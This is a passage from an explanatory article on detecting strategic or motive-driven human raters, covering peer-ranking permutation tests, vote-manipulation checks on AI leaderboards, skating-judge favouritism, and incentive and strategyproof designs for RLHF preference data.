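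One of the writers, Farah, has to rank the answers by Gus, Hana and Ivan. The table shows the totals without her ranking and with two rankings she might give.

| Answer by | Total without Farah's ranking | Farah ranks honestly: Gus, Hana, Ivan | Farah puts Hana last: Gus, Ivan, Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hana | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Farah | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Jo | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ivan | 6 | 9 | 8 |
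| **Farah's place** | | **third** | **joint second** |

Farah never ranks her own answer, but she can improve its place by pushing down her closest rival. Which ranking helps her depends on where her own answer stands, so to rank strategically she has to take her own work into account. The test checks for this dependence. Its null hypothesis is that each person's ranking is statistically independent of that person's own work, as expected of honest reviewers, who ignore their own work when ranking other people's.

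The test has three steps:

1. **Measure how much each ranking helps its author.** Take the place that the author's work reached and subtract the average place it would have reached if the author had ranked at random. A random ranking puts Hana last a third of the time, so Farah's average place would be 2.67. Her honest ranking contributes 3 − 2.67 = 0.33, and her strategic one contributes 2 − 2.67 = −0.67. The test statistic is the sum of these contributions over all reviewers, and manipulation pushes it down.
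2. **Reshuffle the authorship.** Leave all the rankings as they are, but pretend that different people wrote the works, and calculate the sum again. Skip any arrangement in which someone would have ranked their own work. Repeat this for every remaining arrangement or for a large random sample.
3. **Compare.** If the real sum falls among the lowest 5% of the reshuffled sums, reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

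The reshuffling is necessary because an honest ranking may help its author by luck. If everyone ignores their own work, the rankings don't depend on who wrote what. The real authorship is then one of many equally likely arrangements, so its sum falls in the lowest 5% at most 5% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for any method of combining the rankings. The guarantee also requires no model of how people cheat.

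An analyst who uses a random sample of 100 reshuffles should count the real authorship as one of the 100. Otherwise, a cut-off meant to give 5% false alarms can give 6/101, or 5.9%. The group must also be large enough. If five writers each rank three answers, at most four arrangements are possible, so even the lowest sum would occur by chance at least a quarter of the time.

An organiser who has impartial rankings, such as a teacher's own, can add them to the first step. The test then calculates how much Farah's ranking would have helped her if everyone else had ranked impartially. This matters because people who manipulate their rankings usually have to guess how others will rank, and the natural guess is that most will be honest.

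### Random assignment and independent errors

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the company randomly assigns which answers each writer ranks. If writers could choose, someone who sincerely considered her closest rival overrated might volunteer to rank that rival's answer. Her honest opinion would then help her own answer more than we would expect from a reshuffle. The company can still fix the pattern of the assignment, such as how many answers any two writers both rank, as long as it randomly places writers and answers within that pattern.

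The other assumption is that reviewers' honest errors and tastes are unrelated to their own work. Cases like Ana's can violate it. A writer who sincerely dislikes long answers will probably write a short one and rank long ones low. If her closest rivals wrote long answers, her honest ranking helps her. With enough such writers, the test could detect manipulation where there was none. Knowing a rater's stake therefore separates motive from taste only if the rater's taste did not also shape their own work.

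Stelmakh and colleagues simulated one likely violation of this assumption. Models of peer grading suggest that students who do better work also grade more accurately. When the simulations included this pattern, false alarms stayed within the 5% limit. Students who do strong work gain most from reversing the true order, so when they grade accurately they act against their own interest, which makes the test more cautious. The simulations did not cover tastes such as the preference for short answers.

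### Fifty-five students who had to cheat

To find out how people manipulate rankings, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a game with 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University and instructed them to manipulate the rankings. Real homework would have given the researchers little data, because many students would have refused to cheat.

Each game had 20 players, each with a different value from 1 to 20 that represented the quality of their work. A player knew their own value and those of four others, and had to rank those four. In the first four rounds, the students knew that their opponents were programs that always ranked honestly. After each of these rounds, they learned whether their strategy was better than a random ranking, and after the second round they also received a hint. In the fifth round, they played against one another.

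The researchers identified the strategies from the rankings and the students' written explanations. The table shows how a player with a value of 10 would rank opponents with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is from highest to lowest.

| Strategy | Ranking | Result against honest opponents | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the true order | 2, 7, 12, 16 | No gain on average | 50% | 3% |
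| Put the closest rivals last ("Distance") | 2, 16, 7, 12 | Gain for players of any value | 37% | 96% |
| Reverse if in the top half, otherwise be honest | 16, 12, 7, 2 | Gain for players of any value | 9% | 1% |
| Put better players last | 2, 7, 16, 12 | Gain on average, but a loss for some | 2% | 0% |
| Put worse players last | 12, 16, 7, 2 | Loss | 2% | 0% |

The percentages leave out a few students whose strategy the researchers couldn't classify. Half of the students began with a strategy that gained them nothing, and almost all found a good one by the fourth round.

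The researchers then repeatedly drew 20 of the 55 students to fill the 20 roles and ran the test on their rankings at the 5% level. They used the true order as the impartial ranking.

| Round | Opponents | Students using Distance | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest programs | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest programs | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest programs | 93% | 87% | 16% |
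| 4 | Honest programs | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 78% | 9% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, detection generally improved as the students became better at cheating, because the test is for detecting manipulation that works. A student who always reverses the true order isn't using their own value, so the null hypothesis is true of that student. The test therefore misses people who cheat badly, although their rankings can do as much damage to the final order.

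Without impartial rankings, the test did little better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time, and in two rounds it did worse. This version measures each ranking's effect among the other students' rankings, which were also manipulated, and a strategy designed to beat honest rankings does not necessarily work against manipulated ones.

Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the 9% in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment. In some assignments, most players can't improve their place whatever they do, which leaves little to detect. To check this, they simulated players who used the students' strategies in the same proportions and gave them 1,000 new assignments. With impartial rankings, the test could detect manipulation in the fifth round too. Most students were still using Distance, and the main alternative, designed to counter Distance, also works against honest opponents.

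The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The researchers couldn't classify 18 of the 55 students in that round, and the simulated players copied only the other 37. If the 18 were confused and ranked roughly at random, real detection would be lower than in the simulation. An organiser also gets only one assignment per course, so bad luck of this kind could hide cheating in any class. Combining results from several courses reduces that risk.

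Nearly everyone in the experiment cheated and the impartial ranking was perfect, both of which helped the test. Simulations suggest that the ranking does not have to be perfect. The test still worked when the ranking had enough error to swap two works three places apart about 24% of the time.

### Public votes on AI models

Motive-driven raters are harder to detect on leaderboards that rank AI models by public vote. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some voters may want a particular model to win, but the site's operators usually don't know who these voters are or which model they favour. The operators can only compare each voter's record with ordinary voting.

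*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Chatbot Arena's developers, proposes a test of this kind. From past votes, the site estimates how likely an ordinary voter is to make each choice. It multiplies these probabilities over a voter's whole record to get a likelihood L, and calculates

T = −2 ln L

A large T means an improbable record. The site then simulates many ordinary voters with records of the same length and flags the real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a T at least as large.

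The number of votes this takes depends on how unusual the choices are. Suppose ordinary voters choose a certain model in 30% of its comparisons, and one voter chooses it every time. An ordinary voter would do this four times in a row with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.8%, so four votes are enough for a flag at a 1% cut-off. But the researchers' dataset contained 477,322 voters, and that cut-off could flag about 4,800 of them by chance. To expect fewer than one false flag, the site would need 11 votes in a row for the model. The average voter in the dataset cast 3.5 votes across all models.

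The test assumes that votes are independent and that ordinary voters have similar preferences. Someone who asks only about chemistry, or votes only on answers in Persian, may have good reasons to prefer a model that most people don't. Someone who usually votes honestly is also harder to detect.

The researchers tried adding random noise to the published ratings, so that votes based on the public ranking would differ from votes based on the answers. More noise made manipulation easier to detect but also made the leaderboard less accurate. They conclude that a site can't completely prevent manipulation by someone with enough resources, but can make it much more expensive.

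Other leaderboards use similar tests. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing AI answers to questions about scientific literature, adopted an earlier method from Chatbot Arena. Each new vote gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of past votes on the same comparison that were at least as favourable to one side. The site combines a voter's p-values into

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_j)

and compares M with a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It makes this comparison at five random points in the voter's record and divides the allowed error rate by five, because repeated checks would otherwise produce more false alarms. With an overall error rate of 5%, a voter who kept making choices with a p-value of 0.1 would cross the threshold at the sixth vote, when M is 27.6 and the threshold is 26.2.

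*3D Arena* (2025), where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects, requires voters to log in and tests how often each one agrees with the consensus. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts at a p-value cut-off of 0.00001. If all voters had the same tastes and voted independently, chance would produce about 0.08 flags, so nearly all of the 31 really do vote differently from the rest, but the test doesn't show why. *3D Arena* also treats the accounts that passed the test as authentic, but an account with only a few votes would pass whatever its owner's motive.

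Before the 2025 work, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, vote limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and further checks that voters are human. Its current site, Arena, calculates ratings with a Bradley-Terry model that adjusts for answer style. Like the group coefficient in BA-DPO, this adjustment can reduce the effect of a shared preference for a style, but it can't identify a voter who has a stake in one of the models.

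If logins showed which voters worked for an AI developer, the site could run a better test by checking whether employees favour their employer's model more than other voters do. Similarly, sports researchers know each judge's nationality, so they can test whether judges favour athletes from their own country more than other judges do.

### Skating judges and their compatriots

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which figure skating judge had given which mark. It hoped judges would stop making deals if nobody could check whether they had kept them. The secrecy also prevented outsiders from comparing a judge's marks with the rest of the panel's.

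Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found a way to measure favouritism without that information. The membership of each panel was still possible to work out, so Zitzewitz compared the same skater's scores with and without a judge from the skater's country:

score = skater's usual level + leniency of the round + b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + noise

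If skaters perform equally well with and without a compatriot on the panel, b measures the advantage of having one. That advantage includes the compatriot's favouritism and any help from other judges who are trading votes.

The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was about 20% larger after the union made the marks anonymous, although an increase of that size could be due to chance. Across 15,159 performances under the scoring system that followed, a compatriot on the panel added about 0.6 points to an average total of 59, with a standard error of 0.23.

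Zitzewitz tested whether skaters skate better, or enter different events, when a compatriot is judging. He looked at the parts of the score that leave little to judges' opinions, such as the points for the difficulty of the planned jumps and the deductions for falls. A compatriot on the panel had no detectable effect on these, but raised the marks for quality of execution and artistic presentation. Accounting for whether the event took place in the skater's own country or region reduced the estimates by only about 10%.

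National taste is a more serious alternative, because a Russian judge may sincerely prefer the Russian style, but two findings count against it as the main explanation. The advantage was almost as large for technical execution as for presentation, where style matters more. And in data from before the marks became anonymous, about 70–75% of the total advantage came from higher marks given by judges from other countries, which vote trading can explain but a compatriot's taste can't.

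Zitzewitz concedes that the comparison can't show which scores are right. A compatriot judge might be giving the skater an unfair advantage or correcting for other judges' unfairness. Knowing the judges' nationalities doesn't settle which, and the shared lean creates the same ambiguity in preference data.

### Testing the group without naming anyone

Before the marks became anonymous, judges rated skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of marks for a single performance. A bias that large reaches two standard errors after about 20 performances (0.45 × √20 ≈ 2.0), so an analyst with access to the marks could have tested a judge who had scored that many compatriots. Once the marks were anonymous, nobody outside the union could test individual judges, but the effect on skaters' scores remained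 measurable.

Peer rankings can make it impossible to accuse an individual of manipulation, even when the analyst knows who gave each ranking. Farah's strategic ranking contributed −0.67 to the test statistic, but a writer who sincerely thought Hana's answer was the worst would have given the same ranking. Over a large group, the contributions of honest opinions largely cancel out because they help some authors and hurt others, while manipulation pushes the sum in one direction.

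As with the randomised bonus, a small average effect is easier to detect in a large group than in one person. Suppose manipulation improves an author's place by 0.2 on average, and each ranking's contribution to that average has a standard deviation of 1. If the contributions are roughly independent, the effect across 400 rankings is 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard errors, but few people will ever rank their competitors that often.

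Stelmakh and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test can't support accusations against individuals, because it puts no extra pressure on them. An organiser can use the result to decide whether to adopt a ranking method in which nobody's ranking affects their own place, which removes the incentive to cheat but reduces accuracy somewhat. They also warn against choosing particular subgroups to test and recommend setting the procedure in advance. An organiser who tests ten honest departments separately at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of wrongly finding manipulation in at least one of them.

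## Deciding what to do with a flagged rater

When a test finds manipulation in a group, the organiser can change the rules for everyone. But most of the earlier checks also list individual raters who look suspicious. Before acting on the list, a company should estimate how many of those raters are honest.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are motive-driven, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 950 honest raters. It flags 40 motive-driven raters and about 48 honest ones, so a flagged rater is slightly more likely to be honest than motive-driven.

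If 50 of 1,000 raters are motive-driven, the odds that a given rater is motive-driven are 1 to 19 before the test. The test flags 80% of motive-driven raters and 5% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 16. They become 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the rater, the odds are multiplied by 16 again and the probability rises to 93%.

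| Who counts as flagged | Motive-driven raters flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails one check | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Only those who fail two independent checks | 32 | 2 | 93% |
| Only those who fail two checks, if the second repeats half of the first one's false flags | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| Anyone who fails one check, with only 10 motive-driven raters | 8 | 50 | 14% |

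Requiring two flags means the company misses 18 of the 50 motive-driven raters instead of 10. It also helps much less if both checks wrongly flag the same people. Ana sincerely likes long answers, so a high length coefficient and unusually close agreement with a reviewer who also likes them would both count against her. A trial that randomly switches the bonus on and off is a better second check, because her choices would stay the same. Such a trial needs about 480 ratings per person to detect a 12-point shift reliably. Running it on the 88 flagged raters would take about 42,000 ratings, compared with 480,000 for the whole workforce.

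Some projects already remove raters only after more than one failure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose organisers removed more than 350 raters for failing multiple checks. They used attention tests and asked raters to explain some of their choices in writing, including 28% of choices in the main phase. Auditors looked for repeated low-quality explanations, pasted text and signs of AI use. Written explanations can expose a rater who isn't reading, but they may not reveal a motive, because Ben could write "this one explains more" as easily as Ana could.

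### Comparing the possible responses

Suppose ten raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in length. The raters earn a bonus for matching a reviewer who likes long answers. Two are like Ana and choose the long answer 80% of the time with or without the bonus. Two are like Ben and choose it 80% of the time with the bonus but 40% without it. The other six ignore the bonus and choose it 50% of the time. A test for a preference for long answers flags all four raters who are like Ana or Ben.

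If the company wants the raters' sincere views, the right figure is 54%, which is what the ten would choose without a bonus.

| Response | Share choosing the long answer | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 62% | Treats the effect of the bonus as merit |
| Drop the four flagged raters | 50% | Removes the Anas' sincere views |
| Give the four half weight | 57.5% | Keeps part of the Bens' error and loses part of the Anas' views |
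| Subtract the four raters' extra lean towards length | 50% | Treats a sincere preference as a bias |
| Ask all ten again under flat pay | 54% | Fails if the effect of the bonus persists |
| Change the pay for future work | 54% in new ratings | Leaves the old ratings at 62% and may create a new motive |

Dropping raters is the simplest response, but it often removes the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people had judged the safety of the same 350 items, and 19 of them (15%) were spammers. In the other, 207 people had answered a survey about crowdwork, and 40 of them (19%) were spammers.

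On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the safety data, two filters did better, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average ratings away from those of the real non-spammers, so the safe number to remove was much smaller than the number of spammers.

The filters did poorly because most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people more often than an honest person with unusual views does. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence such as time spent and accuracy on questions with known answers. Their conclusions rest on only two datasets, and they warn that some of the "known" spammers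 may be honest raters the original researchers misjudged.

A model that allows for groups of raters can protect some dissenters. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents one that estimates separate true labels for a majority and a minority. In simulations, it recovered both sets of labels even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data. It overestimated disagreement when disagreement was very rare and underestimated it when disagreement was very common. Some items may also have too few minority raters for the model to distinguish real disagreement from spam. The model would not separate Ana from Ben, because their disagreement with other raters is equally systematic.

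Whether removing a dissenter is a mistake also depends on the rater's role. Unexpected answers are a reason to retrain or remove raters who are there to apply the designers' preferences, but removing raters who are there to represent the public excludes opinions the feedback is meant to include. According to Coyne, developers often don't fully explain why they remove raters who give too many unexpected answers.

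Reducing a rater's weight is a reasonable compromise when the rating contains a weak signal. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers from people with no real opinion, redesigning the question when people form opinions on the spot, fixing the task when it causes the error, and training on stable preferences. Ben's answers are stable, so their consistency tests would classify them as preferences to train on. By their count, filtering by consistency also flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness.

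Subtracting a rater's tilt keeps the rest of their judgement. If Ben is good at spotting factual errors, the company can still learn from the choices where he does so. Ferrara and colleagues found that their correction for length and other features did not reduce the judged quality of the trained model's answers. But the company can learn from raters' choices only how their tilts differ, not how much tilt they share, so if it subtracts the shared tilt, it has to decide how much length should count. Subtracting only the difference between a flagged rater and the others is no more neutral, because it makes the others' taste the standard.

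Asking again under flat pay is the only response in the table that uses evidence about the bonus to treat Ana and Ben differently. It requires a second round of ratings, and the bonus may have a lasting effect. If half its effect persisted, the group's figure would be 58% instead of 54%. Changing the pay rule is cheaper in the long run, but the company needs a new one that doesn't reward another kind of guessing.

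### Bonuses and linear pay

*How Humans Help LLMs* analyses how a company should pay raters when it can check only some of their work. The rater chooses η, the share of pairs to judge carefully. More care costs the rater more effort, and each further increase costs at least as much as the last. The company gains from careful ratings but sees only the results of n checks. The rater passes each check with probability

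P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. For repeated pairs, c = 1 − δ, where δ measures how often careful raters change their minds.

The paper compares each contract with an ideal in which the company can observe η directly. The company does worse than in the ideal because a careful rater can fail checks through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that possibility.

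| Contract | How the rater is paid | The gap shrinks in proportion to | Effect of going from 100 to 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | A salary, plus a fixed bonus for passing enough checks | 1 / √(n log n) | Gap falls by a factor of 2.3 |
| Linear | An amount that rises steadily with the share of checks passed | 1 / n | Gap falls by a factor of 4 |

Under a binary contract, extra care raises a rater's expected pay only if it might lift their score over the threshold. Raters therefore aim slightly above the threshold, and their risk of still missing the bonus falls slowly as the company adds checks. Under linear pay, each passed check adds the same amount, and the variance of the average result falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. The paper proves that no contract can close the gap faster than 1/n.

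Earlier research found that binary contracts were best, with a gap from the ideal that shrank exponentially. But it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, whereas *How Humans Help LLMs* lets them choose any level, which seems more realistic for rating. The paper's convergence rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. If raters are indifferent to risk, a suitable linear contract reaches the ideal with any number of checks.

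More informative checks also improve either contract. The information in one check is c² / (1 − c²η²). At η = 0.8, a repeated pair with δ = 0.1 has c = 0.9 and provides 1.68 units of information. If the company compares the rater with an expert, and each picks the better answer only 70% of the time, c is 0.16 and a check provides 0.026 units. Under linear pay, the company would need about 65 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to get equally close to the ideal.

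### Learning to pass the check

These results rest on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. But a rater who always picks the longer answer passes every consistency check, so a contract that pays for consistency pays that rater more than a careful one.

Paying raters for agreeing with an expert can even penalise careful work. Suppose the pairs are evenly matched, and the expert chooses the long answer 80% of the time, while Ben, judging sincerely, would choose it 40% of the time. If their choices are otherwise independent, he would agree with the expert on 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of pairs. He could raise this to 50% by flipping a coin, and to 80% by always picking the long answer. In the paper's formula, c is −0.12 for Ben's sincere judgements, so he passes fewer checks the more carefully he works.

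*Peer prediction* avoids the need for an expert by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents such a scheme for comparisons, with both bonuses and penalties. It assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. Under this assumption, a rater who expects everyone else to be honest earns most by being honest, and honesty pays better than any other stable outcome in which everyone uses the same strategy. But this guarantee is about reports of private judgements, and raters could instead coordinate on something they can all see, such as which answer is longer.

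Experimental evidence suggests that coordination is a real danger. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which participants could see what they would earn under a simple peer-prediction scheme. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. People with no incentive to be truthful reported more truthfully than they did. The experiment may overstate how honest raters would be without an incentive, because telling the truth took no effort, whereas careful rating does.

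A scheme that rewards honesty on average can also fail to encourage it when the company converts scores into a bonus. The usual guarantees assume that a rater values every extra point equally, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose honest rating earns an average score of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, while following the crowd earns 68 with a standard deviation of 2. If scores are normally distributed and the bonus requires 65, the honest rater gets it 69% of the time and the follower 93%. The researchers propose a stronger standard: honest reporting must give at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as any other strategy. They found that no existing scheme meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible signals.

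Some schemes reward raters with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a platform that changes each worker's weight over time, and calls the scheme truthful if honest feedback earns a worker more long-term influence or payment than misreporting. This could appeal to raters who want to promote a side, since they want influence. But they could also gain influence by rating ordinary prompts honestly, then use it on the few prompts that matter to them, so the company should check those prompts separately.

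### Making manipulation pointless

Even if a rater wants to change the model, a company may be able to combine ratings so that lying doesn't help. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences lack this property.

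Their example has two raters, whom we can call Kim and Lee, and a model that must choose between two responses. Response A scores 0.5 on each of two features, say detail and warmth. Response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Kim cares only about detail and Lee only about warmth. The training method picks the response with the higher total value.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
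| Value to Kim | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Lee | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| Value to Kim, if Kim pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total with Kim's false report** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

Kim gets response B by pretending to dislike warmth. This raises Kim's value from 0.5 to 0.75, at Lee's expense. In the Bradley-Terry model, Kim only has to choose B over A 68% of the time instead of 56%, so no single choice would look odd. In the worst case, one such rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the others.

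Full protection against strategic raters can greatly reduce the total value that raters receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k raters at most 1/k of the total value they could have had. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule with at least three possible outcomes must let one voter decide everything. Rules that involve chance have slightly more freedom, but the same limit applies. Suppose one of ten raters values a response at 1 and the other nine value it at 0, while all ten value a second response at almost 1. If that one rater decides, the first response is chosen and the total value is 1 instead of nearly 10.

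The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof and works under extra assumptions:

1. From each rater's choices, estimate how much weight the rater puts on each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters' weights on length are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.3 and the mean is 0.54. If the last rater claims a weight of 20 instead, the mean rises to 4.14 but the median stays at 0.3.

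The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings per person, so halving that gain takes four times as many ratings from each person. The pairs that raters compare must also cover the full range of ways the model might behave, because a lie could push the model far from its best behaviour.

The method assumes that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features, and that training can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Kim and Lee's example breaks the second assumption, because the model can become more detailed only by becoming less warm. Real answers have similar trade-offs, such as between brevity and completeness, so the guarantee may not cover the cases where raters have the most reason to lie.

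The median can also give the wrong result when views are lopsided. The paper treats the median as approaching the average when there are many raters, but it may not. If 70% of raters put a weight of 1 on length and 30% put a weight of −3 on it, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many raters there are. The method would then favour long answers even though short ones have more total value. Using the median also does nothing about Ben, who wants the bonus and doesn't care what the model learns. If most raters follow the same bonus, the median will reflect it too.

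*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. If each rater always gives the same answer to the same pair, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. An honest rater like Kim would already choose B every time, and so would have no way to exaggerate. But real raters are less consistent, and such a rule also loses information about how strongly people feel.

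### Treating raters fairly

An estimate of a rater's bias is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers any information about an identifiable person. Even a length coefficient stored under a worker code counts if the company can link the code to a name. Some coefficients are especially sensitive, such as one on answers that favour a political party, which is in effect an estimate of the rater's politics. A company should limit who can see these estimates and delete them when it no longer needs them.

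A flag doesn't prove intent. *How Humans Help LLMs* lists exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor ratings, and a rater may also have misunderstood the instructions.

Adjusting a rating should require weaker evidence than punishing a person. If a company considers suspending an honest rater nine times as bad as keeping a motive-driven one, it should suspend someone only when the probability of a motive is above 90%. In the opening example, that probability is 46% after one flag, 57% after two flags with overlapping errors, and 93% after two independent flags. Only the last is high enough, and even then about one suspension in 14 would be a mistake. The company should therefore show raters the choices in question, let them respond to a person who can reverse the decision, and pay them for completed work.

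### What to report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers describe their annotation work, records whether each paper mentions removing annotators and how it resolves disagreements. A report on rater motives needs more detail:

- **The suspicion:** which motive the analyst looked for, which choices it would favour, and whether the analyst chose the test before seeing the data.
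- **The conditions:** the instructions, the pay rule, any penalties, and when raters learned about them.
- **The errors:** how many raters the analyst tested, how many flags chance alone would produce, and whether a second check was independent of the first.
- **The assumptions:** which raters, target or judgement of value fixed the shared level of bias.
- **The response:** how many ratings the company dropped, reweighted or corrected, and what the results would have been without this.
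- **The people:** what happened to flagged raters, and how many successfully challenged the decision.
- **The removed data:** whether the company kept the original ratings. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that they could use, partly because other researchers had lost or never released the spammers' answers.
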